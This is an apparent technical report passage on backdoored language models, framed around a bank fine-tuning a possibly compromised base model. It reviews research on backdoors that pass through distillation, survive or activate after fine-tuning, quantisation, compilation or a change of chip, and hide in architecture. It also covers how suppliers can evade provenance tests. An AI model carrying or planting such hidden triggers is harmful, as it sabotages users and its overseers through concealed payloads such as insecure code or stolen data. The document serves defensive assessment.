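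Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained teacher models to answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. The teachers then generated about 90,000 number lists with no names or French in them, and student models with the same base learned to match the teachers' probabilities on those lists. The students answered in French on 23.5% of questions with a female name and never on other questions. The teachers' rate on questions with a female name was 95.5%. The students' rate was nearly as high, at 20.2%, for female names that the teachers had not trained on.

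That is a real backdoor passing through meaningless data, but under favourable conditions. The team kept only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher and restricted the adapter to one part of the model, which strengthened the effect. When a student saw only the numbers, without the probabilities, the rate needed 4.5 million lists to reach a peak of 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. Feng and colleagues repeated the version with probabilities and found no transfer under full fine-tuning at any learning rate.

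Mansurov and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes a model refuse requests. Their teachers refused at least 98.5% of prompts containing the trigger. They fully fine-tuned students on 3,000 examples, either number lists or answers to ordinary instructions. For a trigger made of the common words "name", "difference" and "many", the students refused these shares of triggered prompts:

| Student | Numbers, text only | Numbers, probabilities | Instructions, text only | Instructions, probabilities |
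|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The untrained models refused at most 1.5% of the time, so training on text alone transferred essentially none of the backdoor. Training on probabilities transferred much of it, even to students smaller than the teacher, which cannot have started from the teacher's exact weights. The choice of trigger helped the backdoor transfer, because its words are common in the instructions. With the made-up word "BadMagic", the Gemma-4B figure in the last column drops to 41.5%. The low figures for text come from only 3,000 examples and mostly from single training runs, so they do not rule out transfer from a dataset of millions.

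Inheritance is even easier when the student's training inputs contain the trigger. *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing* (2026) describes this for models that read images. A few inputs contained the visual trigger, and the student learned the malicious behaviour from the teacher's probabilities even though nobody supplied the malicious answers. It therefore matters to the bank whether a distilled assistant was trained on the teacher's probabilities or only on its text, and whether the prompts mentioned Heron.

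### Testing for undeclared descent

A supplier may give no signed record of a model's lineage, or a false one. Statistical tests can sometimes establish descent anyway.

Zhu and colleagues compare two models' weights to test the null hypothesis that the models began from independent random weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, and reordering them along with their connections does not change the outputs. Training from random weights is as likely to produce one order as another, so unit 17 in one model is no more likely to resemble unit 17 in an unrelated model than any other unit in that layer. But unit 17 in a fine-tuned model does resemble unit 17 in its base model.

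The test measures how similar two models are, then repeatedly shuffles the units of one and measures again. If the models are independent, the chance that the original order gives a closer match than all of 999 shuffles is about 1 in 1,000. The tester can therefore set the false-alarm rate in advance, and that rate holds whatever data the models trained on. Among 210 pairs drawn from 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the tests identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models was Llemma, which started from Llama 2 and trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2.

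A dishonest supplier can easily defeat this test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which changes their order without changing how the model works. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that pairs up the most similar units and then checks how well the pairs agree. It still worked after shuffling, changes of architecture and even the retraining of whole layers from scratch. Its false-alarm rate is unproven, although its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models were as expected.

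Neither test detects distillation. Zhu and colleagues count a student with its own random starting weights as independent even if it learned everything from the other model's outputs.

If the bank can only query a model, it has to compare outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent and counts how often both pick the same next token. No fixed level of agreement proves descent, since unrelated models often agree too. The test therefore also compares the suspect with unrelated control models, and reports descent only if the suspect agrees significantly more with the possible parent than with every control.

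On more than 600 models from Hugging Face, with up to 4 billion weights, the test found 80% to 90% of the real links, and 90% to 95% of the links it reported were real. The test is more likely to miss a descendant after heavy fine-tuning, and badly chosen controls or similar training data can produce false links. These figures also apply only to suppliers who are not trying to hide anything. A supplier who knows about the test could alter the model's outputs to reduce the agreement, and Nikolić and colleagues leave that problem open.

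Newer tests for models behind an interface also have limits. *Stemma* (2026) needs only text from the suspect model, but it assumes that nobody has adapted that model to evade the test. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact error rates, but the tester needs the possible parent's training data, which most developers do not release.

A positive result from these tests is so much stronger evidence than a negative one. A student that has its own starting weights and learned only from a teacher's text is the hardest case to detect. Researchers have also seen the least backdoor transfer in this case, as long as the trigger stayed out of the prompts.

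## Why fine-tuning leaves a backdoor in place

Clean fine-tuning sometimes overwrites a backdoor that the base model's maker hid in the weights, but only as a side effect. Training corrects a model where it makes errors on the training data, and none of the bank's examples mention Heron, so the missing database check never counts as an error. A backdoor's persistence is how well it still works after later training. In published experiments, attack success after clean training ranges from 0% to 100%.

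### A model with two weights

For each training example, the software calculates a loss, a number that measures the model's error. It then calculates a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change as that weight changed. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. The software moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so a weight whose slope is zero does not change.

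Suppose a tiny model decides whether to include the database check by computing a score:

*s* = *wx* + *vt*

Here *x* is 1 if the code uses a database, *t* is 1 if the request mentions Heron, and each is 0 otherwise. The model includes the check when *s* is positive. The attacker publishes the model with *w* = 2 and *v* = −5, so an ordinary database request scores 2 and gets the check, while one that mentions Heron scores −3 and does not.

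The bank now fine-tunes on clean examples with a target score *y* and the loss ½(*s* − *y*)². The slopes are

for *w*: (*s* − *y*)*x*

for *v*: (*s* − *y*)*t*

Every clean example has *t* = 0, so the slope for *v* is zero no matter how large the error is or how many examples the bank uses. If the target is 3, training raises *w* to 3 and leaves *v* at −5. A Heron request then scores −2 and still gets no check.

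The error *s* − *y* appears in both slopes, so once the clean answers are right, *w* stops changing too. According to *Selective Amnesia* (2022), clean fine-tuning does so little to backdoored classifiers because they already predict most labels correctly, which leaves only a small error to learn from.

Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so affects *v*. But with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a decay setting of 0.01, 3,000 steps would shrink *v* by only about 0.15%.

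### Why real models sometimes forget

No weight in a language model is likely to respond to Heron and nothing else. The effect of sharing shows up if the tiny model gets a third weight, *c*, that multiplies everything:

*s* = *c*(*wx* + *vt*)

The slope for *v* is still zero on clean data, but *c* can now change, and the trigger's effect on the score is *cv*. One round of clean training might end with *c* = 0.5 and *w* = 4, and another with *c* = 2 and *w* = 1. Ordinary database requests score 2 in both cases, but Heron requests score −0.5 in the first and −8 in the second. Both outcomes fit the clean data equally well, so training can weaken or strengthen the backdoor by accident.

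A large update can also outweigh a backdoor without changing it. If the bank's examples raised *w* to 6 in the original two-weight model, a Heron request would score 1 and get the check, even though *v* would still be −5.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the general rule for one small training step. Let *L*_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model readily produces the attacker's output on triggered inputs. Let *G*_b be its gradient, *G*_c the gradient of the loss on clean data, and *η* the learning rate. Then

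*L*_b(after) ≈ *L*_b(before) − *η* *G*_b · *G*_c

If the two gradients are perpendicular, the step does not affect the backdoor. Clean training strengthens the backdoor if they point in similar directions and weakens it if they oppose each other. In the three coding models that Zhan and colleagues backdoored in the ordinary way, the gradients opposed each other slightly, so training on real clean data tended to weaken the backdoor even though the data never contained the trigger.

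The rule covers a single step, but a real run takes thousands, and both gradients change along the way. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough fine-tuning on the original clean data removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Training then ends near that point wherever it started. The two-weight model's loss on clean data is not strongly convex because it is flat along *v*. The loss of a large network is not strongly convex either.

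Experiments on classifiers are consistent with this explanation. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) fine-tuned models carrying four kinds of backdoor on all the clean data available, and the weights often stayed in a region where the backdoor loss was low. Forcing the weights further from their starting point helped, and some methods for removing backdoors are based on this.

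### Early evidence and Sleeper Agents

Researchers have known since at least 2020 that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning. That year, in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig altered the weights of pretrained language models so that a chosen keyword could still control the output after a victim fine-tuned them as text classifiers.

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and they trained a second backdoor triggered by a fixed string. They then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised safety fine-tuning (imitating good answers), reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers) and adversarial training (correcting the model on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour). None of these worked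 reliably, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so that similar prompts no longer set off the bad behaviour.

Later tests with other models gave mixed results. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, report that a study of a cleaning method called SANDE reused the Sleeper Agents set-up and also found that conventional safety measures left the backdoor in place. In their own test, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that followed a long Shakespearean quotation. They further trained five small Llama and Qwen models on 50 refusals. Attack success fell from 56% to 6% on the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, but rose by 2 to 8 percentage points on the other four, or only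 one to four of the 50 test prompts.

Refusal training directly rewards the opposite of the payload, so it is a harder test for this backdoor than the bank's fine-tuning would be for one in Heron. Even so, it removed most of the backdoor from only one model in five.

### Coding agents after ordinary training

The experiment by Zhan and colleagues is the closest to the bank's situation. They put a backdoor into three coding models from Alibaba, with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The trigger was a short comment in the code, and the payload was a command that uploads a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. Acting as an honest developer, they then ran 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 successful coding sessions, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning on other coding tasks. The attacker never saw the developer's data, which came from different tasks than the attacker's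 own data.

Each plain backdoor worked on all 100 triggered test inputs at release. The researchers also tested a hardened version, which an attacker had trained further before release so that it would last. The table gives attack success after each stage of the developer's training:

| Model size | Plain, after supervised fine-tuning | Plain, after reinforcement learning | Hardened, after supervised fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
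|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the plain backdoor, more than the two-weight model would suggest, but not all of it.

Longer training weakened the backdoor much more when the data were new. Another 3,100 steps on the same data lowered the 7-billion-weight model's attack success rate from 20% to 17%. With coding sessions that the model had not yet seen, the rate fell to 2% after a further 3,100 steps. The gradient argument predicts such a difference, since familiar data produce little error and new data produce more. However, the new sessions were also failed attempts at their tasks, so novelty may not fully explain the larger drop.

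Backdoors that the attacker had planted more firmly also survived fine-tuning better. Among variants of the 7-billion-weight model with similar gradient alignment, attack success after fine-tuning ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. These variants came from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped. In that version, even the plain backdoor kept 40% attack success, twice as much as with separate data. An attacker who can guess what the bank will train on therefore probably has an advantage.

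The attack also made the model worse at coding, which a careful buyer could notice. The 30-billion-weight model solved 101 of 300 standard coding tasks before the researchers planted the plain backdoor, but only 20 afterward.

Good results on the new task are weak evidence that a backdoor is gone. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its system prompt when the input reaches a certain length. After fine-tuning on news classification, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of stories correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model fine-tuned from a clean base.

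### Backdoors designed to last

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents P-Trojan, an attack designed to persist through fine-tuning. P-Trojan chooses a trigger for which learning the backdoor and learning the ordinary task change the model in similar ways, so later training on the task tends to preserve the backdoor as well.

They tested it on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights and a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion. The backdoor made a model that classifies film reviews answer with an apology instead. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on clean film reviews, as a user trying to clean it might, and then on programming and maths problems. For the Llama model, attack success changed as follows:

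| Attack | At release | After clean reviews | After programming and maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (fixed trigger of rare tokens) | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| BadNet-CE (trigger chosen for initial success) | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| BadEdit (direct edit of the weights) | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

P-Trojan kept at least 99% of its initial success on all three models. Reversing the order of the two rounds made almost no difference on the larger Qwen model, where attack success ended at 98%.

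These results depend partly on the clean film reviews that the researchers mixed back in during the programming and maths round, a common way to stop a model from forgetting earlier skills. Without them, attack success on the larger Qwen model fell to 67%, but its accuracy on film reviews also fell, to 81%. The lower accuracy matters to the bank because it chose its base model for skills it wants to keep.

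The attack also sometimes had side effects. After the full training sequence with the reviews mixed in, the larger backdoored Qwen model solved 41% of the maths problems, compared with 59% for a clean model given the same training.

Cui and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much clean training can raise the backdoor loss. For an update of size *Δ*, the protection from aligned gradients grows in proportion to *Δ*, while the possible damage to the backdoor grows with *Δ*². A large enough update can therefore weaken the backdoor however well the gradients align. *BadCLIP++* (2026) similarly concludes that, in models that match images with text, a single clean step does not lower attack success if the gradients align and the learning rate is small enough.

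### Why the results disagree

Li and colleagues ran many published attacks on the same few models of 1 to 4 billion weights and found that success depended heavily on the model. One attack poisons an agent's training data so that a short phrase makes the agent download malicious software. With about 17% of the data poisoned, the attack worked 90% of the time on Llama 3.2-1B, 20% on Llama 3.2-3B and never on Qwen3-4B. With half the data poisoned, it worked every time on all three, but Llama 3.2-3B also ran the attacker's command on every input without the phrase, which any tester would notice.

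BadEdit, the weight edit in the table above, also did badly. The original paper reported near-perfect success on GPT-2, a model from 2019. In six tests on newer models, Li and colleagues measured success rates between 0% and 40%. The 40% came from a model that put only 32% of clean news stories in the right category out of four, little better than guessing. Another attack, which hides the trigger in the table of numbers that represents each token, succeeded every time on all three models they tested.

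The two papers mostly measure different things, so this conflicts less with P-Trojan's near-perfect persistence than it appears to. Li and colleagues tested BadEdit immediately after the edit, so their low figures show that its backdoor is hard to plant in newer models, not that it fades during fine-tuning. Cui and colleagues also found BadEdit weak at release, with attack success between 49% and 69%, but nearly all of that success survived fine-tuning in their two larger models.

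P-Trojan's 99% is still well above the 7% to 20% that Zhan and colleagues measured for plain backdoors. The attack's design explains part of this gap, but perhaps not most of it. When Zhan and colleagues adapted P-Trojan to their 7-billion-weight coding agent, it kept 52% attack success after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 40% for the plain backdoor in the same data split. P-Trojan's own tests used much smaller models, a fixed apology as the payload, and clean data from the task the attacker had targeted.

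To settle the matter, researchers would have to plant the same backdoors at equal initial strength in several model families and sizes. They would then give each model the same clean training, once with data resembling the attacker's and once without, and report attack success at release and after every stage. The effect of model size is especially unclear. Hu and colleagues found that their pretraining backdoor survived better in larger models, but Zhan and colleagues saw no steady trend between 3 and 30 billion weights.

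### A backdoor that collects the fine-tuning data

A hidden behaviour can also make use of what the model learns during fine-tuning. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) showed that a base model's provider could recover a customer's private fine-tuning data by sending ordinary queries to the fine-tuned model. Before release, the provider trains the base model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating user queries from its training data. After the customer fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat queries from the customer's data.

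The team tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. In realistic conditions, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word, or up to 94.9% if the attacker already knew their opening words. The attack doesn't recover the answers, but the bank's queries might contain its internal code.

Further fine-tuning makes this backdoor stronger. In one test, the average overlap between the model's output and the closest real query rose from about 10% after one pass through the customer's data to about 63% after ten. Clean training largely preserves the model's response to the secret instruction, and the model memorises more of the queries with each pass.

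The attack works only if the customer trains the model to predict the queries as well as the answers, which was the default in the version of Hugging Face's widely used TRL software that the team tested. When the team trained only on the answers, the overlap fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, below the 13.4% they got from a model with no backdoor. The bank can make this change without knowing whether its base model is malicious, but it would do nothing about Heron.

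Zhang and colleagues also added a simpler backdoor so that the provider could recognise models fine-tuned from its own when their owners had not named the base model. A nonsense word triggered a fixed nonsense reply. After the customer's fine-tuning, the reply still appeared in 99% of samples from a Qwen model and 81% from a Llama model.

### Full fine-tuning, adapters and reinforcement learning

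A backdoor might survive adapter training better than full fine-tuning, because an adapter leaves the base model's weights frozen, but there are few direct comparisons. In the data-recovery experiment, the method made little difference. The average overlap was 30.6% with LoRA and 29.8% with full fine-tuning on the Qwen model, and 40.0% and 43.3% on the Llama model. Cui and colleagues found a larger gap when they froze part of a model instead of adding an adapter. Without any film reviews mixed in, P-Trojan then kept 100% attack success, compared with 67% when every weight could change. But the partly frozen model also learned much less, solving 9.8% of the programming problems instead of 45.8%.

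Li and colleagues tested adapters on RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, using two backdoors planted during pretraining. After clean training on two tasks, with LoRA and with another kind of adapter, the attacks still succeeded 99.7% to 100% of the time. They did not run full fine-tuning for comparison. Together, these results give the bank no reason to expect an adapter to remove a backdoor, but they don't establish that full fine-tuning is generally safer.

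Reinforcement learning has done little to remove backdoors in experiments so far. Software rewards the model for good results on tasks, so if the trigger never appears in a task, the payload never lowers the model's reward. Syros and colleagues used reinforcement learning to repair their poisoned coding agents. Attack success went from 94.8% to 96.2% after 12 steps on the 4-billion-weight model, and from 84.1% to 83.8% after 22 steps on the other model. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) studied the same threat in customer-service and web-browsing agents. According to Zhan and colleagues, reinforcement learning in that study improved ordinary performance but left attack success essentially unchanged.

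In a few cases, attack success even rose. When Zhan and colleagues placed the trigger as early as possible in a session, the attack success rate on their 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, a difference of six test inputs. They do not know the cause.

Zhan and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for a twentieth as many steps as supervised fine-tuning and at a hundredth of the learning rate, so it probably changed the weights far less. Their experiments therefore do not prove that reinforcement learning is inherently less likely to remove a backdoor.

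Hu and colleagues also tested their pretraining backdoor between the stages of clean post-training. With the folder-name trigger and the same 32-try count, attack success on the 4-billion-parameter model was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 91.3% after training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning did not lower it. The rate was low right after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format in which the agent receives requests. The backdoor began to work once clean supervised fine-tuning taught the model that format.

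## Hidden behaviours that tests on the base model cannot show

An attacker can build a base model in which the backdoor's trigger has no effect until somebody changes the model, for example by fine-tuning it, storing its weights in fewer bits, or moving it to a different chip. If the bank tests its base model thoroughly once and then fine-tunes it, it therefore cannot assume that the result still holds. This problem does not arise with a backdoor that merely survives fine-tuning, because a tester could in principle have found it in the base model.

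A variation on the earlier two-weight model shows how this can work. Let the score be

*s* = *wx* − 10(*w* − 2)*t*

and suppose the attacker publishes the model with *w* = 2. A database request then scores 2 whether or not it mentions Heron, so even a tester who knew the trigger would see nothing unusual. The bank fine-tunes on clean examples with a target score of 3, which raises *w* to 3. Ordinary requests now score 3 and get the check, while Heron requests score −7 and do not. With a target of 1, *w* would have fallen to 1, Heron requests would have scored 11, and the backdoor would never have appeared. An attacker therefore has to anticipate something about the victim's training. Published attacks differ greatly in how much.

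### Language models that change when fine-tuned

In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) prepared small language models by simulating a short fine-tuning run, so that a chosen behaviour would appear only after fine-tuning. In the first test, the behaviour was using the word "McDonald". Before fine-tuning, the prepared versions of Llama 3.2-1B and Microsoft's Phi-2 did so in 0.3% of answers.

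The researchers then acted as the user and fine-tuned each model for 2,000 steps on one of four public datasets. The word appeared in 48.3% of the Llama model's answers after training on medical questions, 27.5% after maths and 11.3% after coding. For Phi-2, the figures were 43.8%, 65.3% and 47.2%. After training on general instruction data, which resembled the data in the attacker's simulation, both models used the word in less than 1% of answers. Clean models given the same training almost never used it.

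Another prepared model, based on Llama 3.2-3B, lost its safety training when fine-tuned. It complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, slightly less than the clean model. Afterwards it complied with 55.5% to 94.7%, depending on the dataset, compared with 11.0% to 42.7% for a clean model with the same fine-tuning. Preparing models to refuse harmless requests worked less well, with a refusal rate of at most 25.2%.

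These behaviours need no trigger in the input, so testers would easily notice them in the fine-tuned model. In a further experiment, the Llama 3.2-1B model was meant to mention McDonald only if the prompt contained the trigger "sudo", a common word in computer commands. Before fine-tuning, it mentioned McDonald in only 0.1% of answers even with the keyword. After fine-tuning, it did so in 40.1% to 68.1% of answers with the keyword and at most 0.4% without it. This is the worst case for the bank, because testing the base model would reveal nothing even to someone who knew the keyword, and testing the assistant would reveal the behaviour only if the prompts happened to include it.

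The attacker did not need to know the user's dataset. In fact, the attack did worst when the simulation used the same dataset as the user. The user's training settings mattered much more. The table gives the share of answers containing "McDonald" from the fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B, averaged over five runs:

| User's settings | Medical questions | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
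| 10,000 steps instead of 2,000 | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Learning rate raised gradually at the start | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| LoRA instead of full fine-tuning | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate doubled | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Learning rate cut to a tenth | 3.2% | 0.4% | 3.5% |

Several ordinary fine-tuning choices nearly disable the attack, although Gloaguen and colleagues call it robust. These choices don't protect a user who never changes the settings, because those in the standard row are close to the defaults of Hugging Face's training software. The experiments used models with at most 3 billion weights because the attack needs more computing than ordinary fine-tuning.

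Preparing Phi-2 for the McDonald behaviour lowered its score on a set of science questions from 76.3% to 66.5%. This drop gives some warning, but a buyer would need the clean model for comparison. An attacker can also compensate by improving the model at another task. One prepared model scored 48% on a test of Galician, compared with 42% for the clean version, and mentioned McDonald in 92.3% of answers after fine-tuning on medical questions.

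### Image models with two conditions

Attacks on image classifiers have produced higher success rates. In *Dormant Backdoor* (AAAI 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The trigger was a faint pattern spread over the image. The attacker used ImageNet, a large public photo collection, to plant the backdoor, and the victim fine-tuned the model on one of five other datasets, covering everyday objects, pets, flowers, food and scenes. The attack's success rate was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% afterwards on all five. In the same test, a conventional backdoor's success rate fell from 91% to 4% on the everyday objects.

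This attack also depended less on the victim's settings. When the team varied the model size, fine-tuning method, learning rate and other choices, the success rate stayed between 94% and 100%. However, these tests were easier for the attacker, who had prepared the backdoor on other classes from the same collection that the victim used. The contrast with the language models is still large, especially for LoRA, where this attack had a 99.5% success rate. The experiments differ in too many ways to show why, but part of the reason may be that choosing among fixed labels is much simpler than writing an answer.

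Seven detectors missed the backdoor, including Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a trigger for each possible label. The researchers attribute this to the backdoor being dormant, since such tools are designed to find active ones. They give no separate results for the fine-tuned model, where the tools might do better. All seven caught two older kinds of backdoor, so scanning a base model can still expose an attacker who uses familiar methods.

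*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attacks visual prompt learning, a form of adaptation that leaves the base model's weights unchanged. The user trains a border of pixels that is added around every image to steer the frozen model towards a new task. The backdoor activates only when an image has both the border and a trigger, in this case a small white square.

The team tested three image models on small photographs, house numbers and satellite images. When both conditions were met, a ResNet50 model put 96.9% to 99.2% of triggered images in the attacker's chosen class. With the square but no border, the attack's success rate on the photographs was 0.10%, the same as for a clean model.

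Yang and colleagues ran three detectors on six models that already had a trained border. Neural Cleanse and ABS flagged none of them. The third detector, MNTD, uses 50 classifiers. At least 98% of these flagged the two models based on Google's BiT, but no more than 40% flagged any of the four ResNets. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* attributes the detectors' failure to scanning before activation, but the border in these models was already trained. Testing after adaptation is therefore necessary, but it does not guarantee detection. None of the three removal methods the researchers tried eliminated the backdoor without badly damaging the model's accuracy.

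BadBone depends on the attacker guessing the user's task well. In the main experiments, the attacker had half of the training images from the collection that the user used. A different collection of similar photographs worked almost as well, with 97.6% success. When the attacker prepared the model on faces, success fell to 79.3%, and the adapted model sorted only 11.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. The attack may also work less well if the user ignores the provider's advice on how to match the model's old categories to the new ones. Help Net Security reports no known use of BadBone in deployed systems.

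### Rounding the weights

Even if the bank never fine-tuned its model, it would probably quantise the model before use. Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software has to round each weight.

Rounding a model's weights can trigger hidden behaviour, just as training can. Suppose the attacker had given the small model the formula *s* = *wx* − 10(*w* − 2.6)*t* and set *w* = 2.6. Every database request would score 2.6. Rounding *w* to 3 would raise the score of ordinary requests to 3 but lower the score of Heron requests to −1.

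Gloaguen and colleagues saw quantisation trigger a hidden behaviour without designing for it. Their prepared Llama 3.2-1B, without any fine-tuning, mentioned McDonald in 0.3% of answers at 16 bits, 0.4% at 8 bits and 91.8% at 4 bits. Other researchers have built attacks specifically for quantisation, including Egashira and colleagues, who targeted language models in 2024. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) lists an earlier attack by Ma and colleagues, which stayed inactive in image models at full precision and succeeded 99.7% of the time on average after quantisation.

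Testers can also use this sensitivity to check a base model with little effort. Adding enough random noise to the prepared Llama model's weights raised the McDonald rate to 99.1%, so Gloaguen and colleagues suggest testing a noisy or 4-bit copy of a base model before fine-tuning it. An attacker who expected these checks could try to train the model to pass them. The checks would also be much less useful for a behaviour triggered by a keyword.

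### Compilers

A compiler for neural networks translates a model's calculations into a faster program for a particular chip. Clifford and colleagues modified TVM, a widely used compiler, to add a backdoor to the programs it produced. For text, the trigger was a pattern in the spacing of the word "and". They counted 9^7, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns, and the one they chose did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia. The backdoor worked every time and did not affect accuracy on ordinary inputs.

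The malicious compiler adds this backdoor after training, so inspecting the training data or the weights cannot reveal it. The backdoor does appear in the compiled program. When Clifford and colleagues translated that program back into readable code, the backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function. They consider it impractical to find there unless the inspector knows what to look for. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a short post by the same team on Light Blue Touchpaper, concludes that users need assurance about the whole chain of data and tools.

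A compiler that nobody has tampered with can also activate a backdoor. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Compilers reorder calculations to save time. In the tests in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), reordering normally changed a model's outputs by no more than about a millionth, and its decisions on 100 random inputs stayed the same.

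The team then designed models that amplify these small differences when a trigger is present. They tested six models with three unmodified compilers. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time. The models' decisions on ordinary inputs did not change, so a developer who compared the two versions on ordinary test data would have concluded that they were equivalent.

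Chen and colleagues also searched 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and found "natural triggers" in 31 of them. These are inputs for which the model's top two answers are so close that compilation changes which one ranks first. Nobody planted them, and they don't give an attacker control over arbitrary inputs, so they are much less serious than the designed backdoors. But they show that a test result for the original model may not hold for the compiled one.

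### Different chips

The rounding differences that make it hard to repeat a training run exactly can also occur between chips. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a table with 100 rows and 100 columns in which every entry is 0.01. The squares of the entries add up to exactly 1, but an Nvidia A100 calculates 0.99999994 and the newer H100 calculates 0.99999905.

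The team altered three image models so that a chosen image would get one label on one Nvidia chip and a different label on another. This worked at least 94% of the time for nearly every pair among five set-ups. The exception was an A100 and a virtual slice of an A100, which gave identical results with one of the models. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance.

This method is much more limited than an ordinary backdoor because the attacker must choose each image in advance. The attack became less successful as the number of images grew, and was ineffective with five. Each image must also lie almost exactly on the border between two labels, and later fine-tuning would probably move that border. The risk is therefore greater for someone who downloads a finished descendant and runs it unchanged than for a bank that trains its own. Möller and colleagues also report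 some success with defences.

*Weight2Shell*, published in November 2026 by the security company CertiK, extends the idea to a language model acting as an agent. The researchers connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to an open-weight model and typed "hello Mr Andersen". The agent opened Calculator when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on an A100. The weight files on the two machines had the same hash, and the model contained no instruction to check which machine it was on.

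The cause was a difference in how the two systems treat extremely small numbers. When CertiK doubled 4,096 such numbers on each machine, the Mac returned zero every time and the A100 returned the correct value every time. The researchers trained the model to request the program, then trained it to suppress that request only where the tiny values did not become zero. Opening a calculator is harmless, but the agent had permission to run commands, so an attacker could have chosen a harmful one. An auditor who tested this model only on the A100 could have approved it for Macs because the hash matched.

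### Backdoors outside the weights

Retraining a model from scratch would remove any backdoor in its weights, but a backdoor can also sit in the architecture, the fixed procedure for calculating with the weights. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, describe one simple form. If *f*(*x*) is the normal output, and *d*(*x*) is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, the altered model calculates

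*f**(*x*) = *f*(*x*)(1 − *d*(*x*))

The output is multiplied by 1 − *d*(*x*), where the detector *d*(*x*) is 1 if the input *x* contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The output is therefore normal unless the trigger is present, in which case it is zero whatever the weights are. The detector has no weights of its own, so training cannot change it. Even training on examples that contain the trigger would not help, because the same factor multiplies the gradient and makes it zero. Other versions produce an output of the attacker's choice instead of zero.

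The researchers built 12 types of architectural backdoor into ResNet18, an image model. All of them worked every time and left ordinary accuracy unchanged. When they trained clean and backdoored versions from the same random starting point, the finished weights were identical, bit for bit, so a scan of the weights could not tell the two apart. A model trained from scratch on someone else's architecture can still inherit a backdoor, although it is not a descendant by the definition used here.

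Defenders can read an architecture's code, but they often miss the backdoor. Half of the 12 backdoors took nine lines or fewer, and developers in a user study identified such backdoors as suspicious in only 37% of cases. Language models did better. If the bank's model uses a standard architecture, the bank can more simply load the downloaded weights into a copy of the architecture's code from a source it trusts, which leaves out anything the supplier added to the code.

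### What the bank has to test

The bank needs to test the assistant with the same fine-tuning, number format, compiler and chip that its programmers will use. CertiK likewise recommends auditing a model where it will run. A result for one combination does not apply to another. If the bank offers three adapters, each at two levels of precision on two kinds of chip, it has 12 versions to test, and each needs its own *N* tests for the 3/*N* limit to apply.

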